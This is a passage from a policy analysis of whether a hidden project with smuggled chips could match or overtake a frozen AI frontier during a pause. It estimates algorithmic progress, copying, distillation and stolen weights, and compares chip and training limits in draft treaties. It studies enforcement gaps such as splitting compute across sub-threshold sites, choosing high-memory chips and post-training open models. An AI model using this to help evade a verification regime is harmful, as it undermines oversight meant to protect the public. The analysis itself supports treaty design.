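Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Cunningham at the evaluation nonprofit METR, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, hence the sevenfold acceleration. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one. He also thinks many fundamental advances could come in quick succession in pretraining as soon as 2027.

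OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and loss falls with more compute as well as with better algorithms, so the chart doesn't show that algorithms now improve seven times as fast. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many chips the older methods would have needed to reach the same loss.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for the two years before that. gw thinks the company fixed its problems, applied the methods it had saved up and then caught up on compute, all within a few months. gw isn't certain of this, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default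 explanation.

That account fits the long-run average. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 0.76 model in 2026, loss fell by about 0.15, or roughly 0.045 a year, which is twice the old slope but less than a third of the new one. The Don't Worry About the Vase post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and that the steep fall began with GPT-5.3.

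The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text. GPT-4o also splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which can shift the score even if the model is no better. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. The blog's author doubts this but does not rule it out.

Measures of ability have accelerated less than loss. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on a benchmark index since October 2025 as they did before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thinks AI probably caused much of this acceleration but has no decisive evidence. On 5 December, METR researchers noted that OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two indexes of ability did not (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s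 perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). They tentatively explain the gap by suggesting that some models make better use of longer outputs than others.

If algorithmic progress has sped up by the same factor of 1.9, a threefold yearly gain becomes about eightfold. That is close to the rumoured "10x/year" that Davidson (2026) reports in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Both figures are weak evidence, because benchmark scores rise with larger runs as well as better methods, and Davidson is guessing at how the labs calculated the rumoured number. Magic's fiftyfold saving over an open model does show that large single gains happen.

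### Progress after pretraining

Loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) lists this among the measure's drawbacks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes the Anthropic loss curve published in reply to Pachocki. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

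Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured how much of this progress occurs without a better base model. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (interval 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models, especially if developers could no longer improve pretraining and put all their effort into the later stages of training.

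This kind of progress would let a hidden project reach a given ability with a weaker base model, and so with less pretraining compute than the loss figures imply. If the project already had a good base model, it could keep improving that model with the kind of training that scattered chips handle best.

### Whether researchers need large clusters to find new methods

If new methods came only from huge experiments, a cut in compute would stop most algorithmic progress. Barnett, who works at MIRI, tested whether new methods need huge experiments by listing 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

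Many of the innovations used very little compute. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about 4×10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. A single H100 at 40 percent of its rated speed could do that in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP, in several cases because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical work. These innovations can still need a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading a large model over many chips, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

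Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if each researcher had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that the same is true of American export controls in rival countries.

The study leaves out some of the compute that research takes, because papers report the experiments that worked and omit the failures. They often omit later tests at larger scale as well, and the closed labs publish little of either. But Barnett's figures also describe what researchers used when compute was plentiful, which is more than they needed. Researchers with few chips would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small models.

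The compute used to develop a typical innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the median innovation of 2028 to take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A cap of eight chips would then restrict this research much more. A 90 percent cut in the world's chip stock would not, because the 2 million chips still permitted could run 2,000 such experiments at once.

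A hidden project with 80,000 H100s performs about 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for 1,000 of these median experiments. A tenth of its chips could run about 100 a year, or fewer if it wasted compute on ideas that failed. A project large enough to repeat GPT-6 Astra's run could therefore do some research of its own. One with a few thousand chips would have to choose between experimenting and training.

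### Whether the gains appear only in large runs

A method that can be found with little compute may help only in a large training run. Gundlach and colleagues looked for such methods by removing improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so improvements that would have multiplied to a 21.7-fold gain if independent gave 7.9-fold when combined. Including methods they could not test themselves, they estimate a total gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues found.

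Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. The larger was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, 29 times as much to reach a higher one, and by extrapolation 77 times as much at 2017 compute levels. The smaller change was Chinchilla scaling, a corrected rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data.

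Extrapolated to 2023, all the methods studied add up to a 3,360-fold gain. Transformers account for 352-fold and the new scaling rule for 3.7-fold, which leaves only 2.6-fold for everything else. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, so this is a very long extrapolation. If it is roughly right, much of what looked like steady progress in algorithms came from training budgets that grew about fourfold a year and would stop growing in a pause.

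Patel and Han suggest a similar reading of their results. They think model research mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping big runs stable and within memory and bandwidth limits. Better data helped small models a great deal, but they expect it to matter less for large ones, which can learn from huge amounts of mediocre text.

Davidson, in a post on whether AI could rapidly improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, thinks the effect of scale on measured algorithmic gains is real but small, because labs probably compare models at most a year apart. He illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a lab trains one model with 10^25 FLOP and another a year later with 3×10^25 FLOP, and matching the second with the old methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP. The lab would report a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, it should use the new methods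 to train a model with the old budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods needed 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

On those numbers, holding compute fixed slows progress but doesn't come close to stopping it. Davidson asks AI companies to publish their actual figures. Until they do, the size of the slowdown is unknown, and it may be larger in a pause, because a pause would cut lawful training runs rather than hold them steady.

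Some algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs. A hidden project that can repeat a 10^27 FLOP run gets the full benefit of the methods that work at that size, but one limited to 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP gets less from them. Dividing the smaller project's chip needs by the frontier's yearly efficiency gain would therefore make it look more capable than it is.

AI systems that help with research, by contrast, speed it up. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson estimates that extra labour, much of it from AI, has already roughly doubled the pace of research without running into a shortage of compute, though he thinks a shortage could slow progress later. A pause on training might not stop people from using existing models for research, but those models need chips to run.

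If a pause cut compute but left research legal, better algorithms would probably reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 to 3 each year, and 2 is a reasonable guess. This range is based on old rates of progress and small experiments. If the burst of progress in 2026 came mostly from better algorithms, and AI researchers could sustain it with fewer chips, the true factor could be well above 3.

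### Whether new methods would reach a hidden project

Methods have spread easily between organisations in the past. Barnett found that DeepSeek-V3 used 17 of the innovations he studied, only five of which DeepSeek had developed itself. The true share is probably lower, since developers tend to cite their own work. But the other twelve were in published papers, and a government might restrict publication during a pause.

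The AI Futures Project member who estimated leaks of 38, 24 and 7 percent assumed that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data, and half from training compute, which a thief gets by stealing a finished model's weights. Each estimate is the average of the leaks from the two halves. If companies publish their research, 67 percent of the algorithmic half and 10 percent of the weights would leak, which averages to about 38 percent.

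A project that trains its own model needs only the algorithmic half. The table applies those shares to a run that takes 40,000 H100s for a year, assuming that lawful developers improve their methods threefold a year and that the hidden project finds no improvements itself. With a 67 percent leak, for example, the project's methods improve 3^0.67, or about 2.1-fold, a year.

| Who sees the research | Algorithmic progress leaked | Weights leaked | All progress leaked | Chips needed after 1 year | Chips needed after 2 years |
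|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 67% | 10% | 38% | 19,000 | 9,200 |
| Selected auditors, who report on it | 47% | 1% | 24% | 24,000 | 14,000 |
| Auditors almost cut off from the world | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 34,000 | 29,000 |

Over two years, a cheater would need three times as many chips under the strictest secrecy rule as under full publication. But secrecy also limits what the wider world learns about safety. The same author estimates that it would get 90 percent of the information that matters for safety decisions under full publication, 40 percent with selected auditors, and none under the strictest rule. The shares of algorithmic progress come from the AI Futures Project's supplement on transparency, and the other leak figures are the author's own. All of these figures are for Plan A, which has a large lawful AI industry. In a short pause with little lawful training, there would be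 less new progress to leak.

A government with its own leading labs has the least need for leaks. It could staff a hidden project with people who already know the best methods, including some that no lab has yet used in a large run. If gw is right that OpenAI held two years of unused research at the start of 2026, the first large improvement during a pause might need no new discoveries. Allowing research but banning the use of some results would add to such a backlog. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, warns that a defector could gain a big advantage almost at once by using every method that companies had published but regulators had banned.

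Forethought suggests three ways to keep software progress from helping covert projects. Lawful developers could improve their information security, favour scale-dependent methods that are of little use to anyone with few chips, or design software and chips together so that the best methods run very inefficiently on older hardware. Favouring scale-dependent methods relies on lawful training runs being much larger than hidden ones, but in a pause that bans large runs, the hidden project's may be the largest in the world. Designing for new hardware would work better against smuggled H100s, but a one- or two-year pause leaves little time to build the new chips.

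## Matching a frozen frontier versus going beyond it

A hidden project that only wants to match the best model from before the pause knows that this is possible and roughly how others did it. A project that wants to go further has to find out for itself what works, which is what AI companies spend most of their development compute on. A stock of chips that is plenty for matching the frontier can therefore be far too small for going beyond it.

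### What companies spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of models it released. Most of that $500 million probably went to GPT-4.5, which trained on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. The other 90 percent of the spending went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, so they include some projections.

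*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the exercise for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Total spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8 |
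| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4 |

A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can see which ideas worked. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's figure depends on a very uncertain estimate for one video model, and without that model the share it spent on final runs falls to about 12 percent. Three companies are too few to settle how much a follower saves. But both followers still spent several times as much on other work as on final runs, so copying did not remove their need to experiment.

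These are shares of spending, and therefore of chip time. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs would make up a larger share of the FLOP. Chip time is the better measure for a hidden project, since a chip waiting for the next experiment can't do anything else.

At $2 to $3 per H100-hour, OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute would have rented 190,000 to 285,000 H100s all year. The $9 billion projected for 2025 would rent 340,000 to 510,000. Epoch AI's chip counts give a similar figure: OpenAI had access to an average of about 900,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 and used about half of them for research and development. For 2026, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute. If half of that again goes to research and development, it would rent about 1 to 1.4 million H100s all year. A hidden project with 500,000 H100s would then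 have at most half as many as OpenAI uses for research and development.

### Why copying is cheaper

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether companies that far behind in compute can stay competitive by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' models.

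Copying has often been quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. DeepSeek's version, R1, took about 4×10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4×10^25 for o1. Copying is easier partly because developers already know that the result is possible, which makes a concentrated effort worthwhile.

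Training on a stronger model's outputs, usually called distillation, saves more compute. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. After training on R1's outputs, a model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 33.8 percent. About 4 billion tokens of output, or roughly 16 gigabytes of text, can be enough for this. Anthropic says MiniMax drew more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models.

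Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach broadly similar ability several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. Distilled models tend to do worse on questions that need a lot of knowledge, and their developers still have to do large amounts of reinforcement learning themselves. Leading labs can also withhold their best models from the public. A cheater might still be able to distill models during a pause, because lawful services would keep answering questions and the cheater could have collected outputs beforehand.

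Epoch AI's data on individual models show how large the savings can be. The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148.2 |

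Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 five months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. It slightly outscored Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's compute. Around 460 H100s could do Kimi K2.5's final training run in a year. These comparisons somewhat overstate the savings. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, xAI probably used far more compute on Grok 4 than it needed, and a developer can tune a model to do well on benchmarks. Kimi K2.5's total also leaves out the compute Moonshot used for experiments. Even so, a tenfold saving within half a year is much more than better algorithms alone would give under any of the usual estimates.

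### How far followers trail

Open-weight models trail the frontier by months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in an earlier analysis. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The lag was about seven months on a test of following furniture assembly from photographs, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The true lag is probably longer, since leading companies don't release all their strongest models.

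Open-weight models lag the frontier by four to eight months, so on the first day of a pause, a hidden project could download one and improve it without repeating its pretraining.

The lag also gives a rough estimate of how much copying helps. If the frontier's training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, the leaders' effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, or about 2.5-fold in four months and 6-fold in eight. Followers with a tenth of the leaders' training compute therefore perform as if they had between a sixth and two-fifths of it. Copying would then be equivalent to having roughly two to four times as much compute, which agrees with Epoch AI's guess of several-fold.

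Followers keep pace only by copying the leaders. If the frontier froze, they would probably reach it within a year or so. After that, they would have to make new advances themselves, and Epoch AI doubts that companies short of compute are better at this. DeepSeek has invented important methods, and such companies have more reason to take risks on ideas that could save a lot of compute. But OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, the rules for scaling them up, and reasoning models.

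### How long better methods take to close a gap

Suppose a hidden project can afford only one-hundredth of the training compute that its target model took. If better methods cut the compute needed by the same factor every year, the wait until the project can afford the run is:

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

| Gap in training compute | 1.5-fold gain a year | 2-fold | 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
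| 3-fold | 2.7 years | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 10-fold | 5.7 years | 3.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 100-fold | 11.4 years | 6.6 years | 4.2 years |

If training efficiency doubles each year, the earlier best guess for a pause that leaves research legal, a project can close a fourfold compute gap by waiting two years, but it must then still do the training run. A project with 10,000 H100s, which can do about an eighth of GPT-6 Astra's run in a year, would wait three years and then train for one year.

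The formula assumes that the target stands still. If lawful developers keep improving, the bottom line becomes the difference between two rates:

years = ln(gap) ÷ [ln(project's yearly gain) − ln(frontier's yearly growth in effective compute)]

If the hidden project and the lawful side get the same new methods and neither adds chips, the gap between them never closes. If only the lawful side adds chips, the hidden project falls further behind every year.

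The formula also treats efficiency as a single number, but the scale effects measured by Gundlach and colleagues mean that a small project gains less from the same discovery. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that methods that help at any scale cut compute needs by up to 3.5-fold, but that the most important advances require a lot of compute. A project limited to methods that help at any scale could therefore shrink a tenfold compute gap to about threefold, but no further.

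Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. Copying can immediately close a two- to fourfold gap. Methods that companies had worked out but not yet used would have the same effect. The formula also counts only training compute, so it leaves out anything a project could gain by starting with a finished model.

### Stolen weights

A project that only wants to match the frontier could close the gap completely by stealing the best model's weights. A model with a few trillion weights stored as 8-bit numbers takes up a few terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would have data centres limit their outgoing connections so severely that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. Those defences take time to build, and a thief could act before the pause.

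Stolen weights would help less with going beyond a frozen frontier than with matching it. The thief could skip the pretraining run and put its chips into reinforcement learning, which scattered chips handle fairly well. But it would still need experiments to find out what improves the model, and chips to run the model. The weights also don't include the training code or the records of failed experiments, so the thief might be unable to build the next base model.

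### AI systems that choose experiments

Running existing AI systems as researchers could let a project get more out of each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI systems choose experiments compared with human specialists. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data and training small language models. The system under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, carries them out. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100. Twenty-four people with experience at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried the tasks under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each one set the standard:

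compute multiplier = compute the best human needed for a result ÷ compute the AI needed for the same result

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best systems' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

If the result carried over to frontier research, 100,000 hidden chips with Opus 5.5 choosing the experiments would be as productive as 230,000 with the best human experts choosing them. The real gain would probably be smaller, partly because the tasks use a single chip and give quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the humans it was compared with had the scoring method. A multiplier of 2 also means finishing in half the time on the same chip,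 not needing half as many chips, because experiments that run at the same time on a large cluster can learn less from each other.

The multiplier measures how quickly AI systems reach results that humans also reached. The quality of the systems' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new invention, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the strongest runs. The human submissions contained none either, so this doesn't suggest that people would do better in 40 hours. But the test provides no evidence about new inventions, the kind of discovery that has advanced the frontier most.

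AI systems that do research also use chips. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, of which at most $100 was for the H100 and the rest was for running the AI systems. If AI companies charge about twice what it costs them to run a model, which Epoch AI thought plausible for OpenAI in 2024, the AI systems used nearly as much compute as the experiments they designed. A hidden project that did all its research this way would have to split its chips about evenly between the AI systems and their experiments, and the multiplier of 2.3 would shrink to a little over 1. The AI systems' share of the compute is much smaller for large experiments, because an experiment on 1,000 chips uses 1,000 times as much compute per hour but doesn't need 1,000 times as much work from the AI systems.

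The lawful labs use the same systems, so a multiplier helps a hidden project gain on them only if they have stopped. The multiplier doubled every three months because new models kept coming out. During a pause, it will stay limited by the research skill of the project's best existing model unless the project trains a better one.

People who fear an intelligence explosion have this loop in mind. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which raised from 51 to 88 percent the estimated chance that AI systems could keep accelerating progress just by getting better at choosing experiments. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

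Even if such a loop is possible, a small stock of chips would slow it down. Forethought cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, if the explosion would take one year on the 100 million chips that lawful researchers have in the Plan A scenario, a project with 3 million chips, or 1.5 percent of the world's stock, would need nearly twelve years. This is in line with the published estimate of more than a decade. With 500,000 chips, it would need about 40 years. The rule is rough, and a project whose AI systems were already close to an explosion would need less time.

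### What 10,000, 100,000 or 500,000 chips could do

The estimates below assume that the chips stay hidden and work together efficiently, and that the frontier is GPT-6 Astra, trained with 10^27 FLOP. They also assume that better methods halve the compute needed each year and that copying cuts it by another factor of four.

| Hidden H100s | Match the frozen frontier | Keep up the earlier pace | Pass every developer who complies, if lawful training stops |
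|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Perhaps, at the end of two years | No | Unlikely, except in narrow skills |
| 100,000 | Yes, within a year | No | Possibly, by a small margin in the second year |
| 500,000 | Yes, within months | No | Probably, in the second year |

A project with 10,000 H100s could match the frozen frontier only if everything went right. After a year's wait, better methods would have halved the compute needed, and copying would have cut it further, to about 1.25×10^26 FLOP. That is all the chips could do in the second year, so nothing would be left for experiments or a failed run. A better plan would be to download the best open model and improve it, which would probably get the project close to the frontier but not all the way.

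A project with 100,000 chips could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in ten months without better methods or copying. Over two years it would have 200,000 H100-years of compute (an H100-year is one H100 running for a year). The run would take 80,000, leaving 120,000 for experiments. That is less than the followers' ratios in the first table would suggest, but those companies were chasing a moving frontier and building several products.

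A hidden stock of 500,000 chips could not keep up the pre-pause pace. After one year, keeping up would take a training run of about 2.5×10^28 FLOP, four times what those chips could do in a year even if they did nothing else. OpenAI alone appears to use at least twice that many chips for research.

Passing everyone else is the hardest case to judge. Suppose it takes a run equivalent to twice GPT-6 Astra's compute, but a year of better methods has halved the compute needed. The final run would then take 80,000 H100-years. At MiniMax's ratio of total compute to final-run compute, the whole effort would take about 350,000 H100-years, and at OpenAI's about 830,000. Over two years, a project with 500,000 chips would have a million H100-years, enough in either case. A project with 100,000 chips would have 200,000, so it would have to run far fewer experiments than any of the three companies, or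 concentrate on further training a model it had copied or stolen.

If a lab has secretly completed a larger run, near the trend figure of 5×10^27 FLOP, all these requirements grow fivefold. A project with 500,000 chips could still match that model in about ten months, but would probably not have enough compute left to go beyond it. A project with 100,000 chips could match it during a two-year pause only with better methods or copying, and one with 10,000 chips could not match it.

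The last column of the table also depends on the lawful developers making no progress. If the rules let them train, they could stay ahead of even the largest project here after losing 90 percent of their chips, but not after losing 99 percent, because they would then have fewer chips than that project.

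## Size limits on unmonitored chips in draft agreements

Anyone who drafts an agreement to pause AI has to decide how many chips people may own without inspectors knowing. A limit that is too high lets a cheat train a dangerous model without hiding anything, while one that is too low means inspectors have to search ordinary offices and university labs. Published drafts set the limit anywhere from 16 H100s to about 1,000, though one has no such limit.

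### MIRI's limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft from MIRI, sets the lowest limit. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to find these groups, move them if necessary and register the chips. Smaller groups could stay where they are, as long as nobody linked them into a larger one.

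Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on one job over any connection. Three standard servers in the same building, each with eight H100s, would exceed the limit.

The draft would also let anyone train a new model with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to hand over the training code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

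The draft sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, its term for further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that no government could stop people from using these models but think governments could prevent large modifications.

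### Why 16, and what the limit does

The limit of 16 was chosen partly to avoid affecting ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, and a well-funded university lab has about 16. The limit would therefore spare hobbyists and gamers but affect some academic researchers.

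The number also fits the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent of the chips' rated speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Most of the chip counts above assume 40 percent of the 16-bit speed, which would make both times two and a half times as long. The table's last column uses this slower speed and ignores any efficiency loss from training at separate sites.

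| Training run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s, MIRI's assumptions | Time on 16 H100s, slower speed | Clusters of 16 needed to finish in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of monitoring | 10^22 | 7 days | 18 days | 1 |
| Post-training ban | 10^23 | 73 days | 6 months | 1 |
| Training ban | 10^24 | 2 years | 5 years | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6×10^25 | 130 years | 330 years | 165 |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 1,000 years | 2,500 years | 1,250 |
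| GPT-6 Astra | 10^27 | 2,000 years | 5,000 years | 2,500 |

A single legal cluster of 16 H100s is too small to repeat a frontier run, and linking thousands of them wastes much of their compute. By Epoch AI's rule for how much compute is lost by training at separate sites, GPT-6 Astra's run would take about 17,000 clusters, or roughly 270,000 H100s, compared with 40,000 in one building. Memory is another obstacle, since 16 H100s can hold only about 80 billion weights and frontier models probably have trillions.

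The limit does much less to prevent post-training. The owner of a legal 16-chip cluster could exceed the 10^23 threshold for banned post-training in six months at the slower speed, and could do four times that much during a two-year pause. Post-training a good open-weight model is therefore the easiest way around the draft.

The limit would be hard to enforce even if the number is right. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find, but that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* admits that a limit of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable", and deliberately gives ease of monitoring little weight.

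### The memory amendment

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) described a gap in the draft. A cheat could collect thousands of chips, divide them among sites below the size limit and train one model over ordinary internet connections. The draft already prohibited this, because it counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are. But if inspectors found one of the sites, the owner could say it was a small, legal cluster unconnected to any other.

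The original limit counted only computing speed, so a cheat could get more out of each site by choosing chips with a lot of memory for their speed, such as Nvidia's older A100. An H100 is about as fast as three A100s, so a site could have about 48 A100s and stay within the limit. At 80 gigabytes each, they would have 3,840 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough for a model with 240 billion weights, which is three times as large as 16 H100s can hold. A larger model makes better use of a large amount of training compute, so the site would be more useful to the cheat.

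The amendment closes this gap by also requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. An unregistered site could then have only 16 A100s, which have a third of the speed of 16 H100s. The rule would change little for some newer chips. Six B200s have about 1,200 gigabytes and the speed of about 14 H100s, just within both limits.

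MIRI estimates that the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. Both figures come from Rahman's simulator, so they are weak for the same reason as his other large-scale results, because they extrapolate from small experiments.

The extra sites would probably hinder a government more than the extra money. Rahman's most expensive simulated run used about 4,700 clusters, and five times as many would be about 23,500. If each site had a one in 10,000 chance of being exposed in a given year, the chance that all of them stayed hidden that year would fall from 62 percent with 4,700 sites to about 10 percent with 23,500. The exposure rate is invented, but the example shows why MIRI emphasizes the technicians who would have to visit tens of thousands of places.

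Finding one site would not necessarily expose the rest of the project. MIRI expects inspectors to look for network traffic connecting the site to others, although it acknowledges that a cheat could make this difficult. It concludes that such a secret network is highly unlikely to survive. That seems right for a project as large as the one in Rahman's simulation, but it is less convincing for one meant only to pass 10^24 FLOP. Passing that threshold took two clusters in the simulation and would take perhaps ten under the amended rule if the same factor applied.

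### How other drafts compare

Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits set by four proposals. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, each set two limits. Developers need a licence to exceed the lower one, and nobody may exceed the higher one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban large training runs but sets no limit on cluster size.

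The table converts speeds to H100s using MIRI's figure of 990 trillion operations per second per chip. Counting in 8-bit operations would halve the chip counts for the two drafts that set a speed.

| Draft | Oversight of clusters begins at | Larger clusters banned above | Oversight of training begins at | Training banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 16 H100s | no ban | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
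| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | none | none | 10^25 FLOP |

The drafts disagree even more about training than about chips. Two of them set the ban at about 10^27 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-6 Astra's run, so they would allow almost all publicly known training runs if the developers had a licence. MIRI's ban is a thousand times lower and would rule out new runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which took about 3×10^24 FLOP.

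*A Narrow Path* constrains training mainly through its limit on cluster speed. The largest cluster it allows would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, compared with less than ten months for the largest cluster Aguirre allows. A cluster just below Aguirre's licensing threshold could do the final training run of Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, in under six months, while one just below the threshold in *A Narrow Path* would need more than four years.

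Aguirre's training limits are stricter than they look because he counts more kinds of compute toward them. Keep the Future Human includes the compute used to prepare a model's training data. If another AI model produced some of the data, the compute behind that model counts as well, up to the point where a human made a significant change. A small model trained on a frontier model's answers could therefore exceed the limit. MIRI's definition of a training run covers only the computation that adjusts a model's weights, so a cheater who copies a stronger model this way uses less of the allowance.

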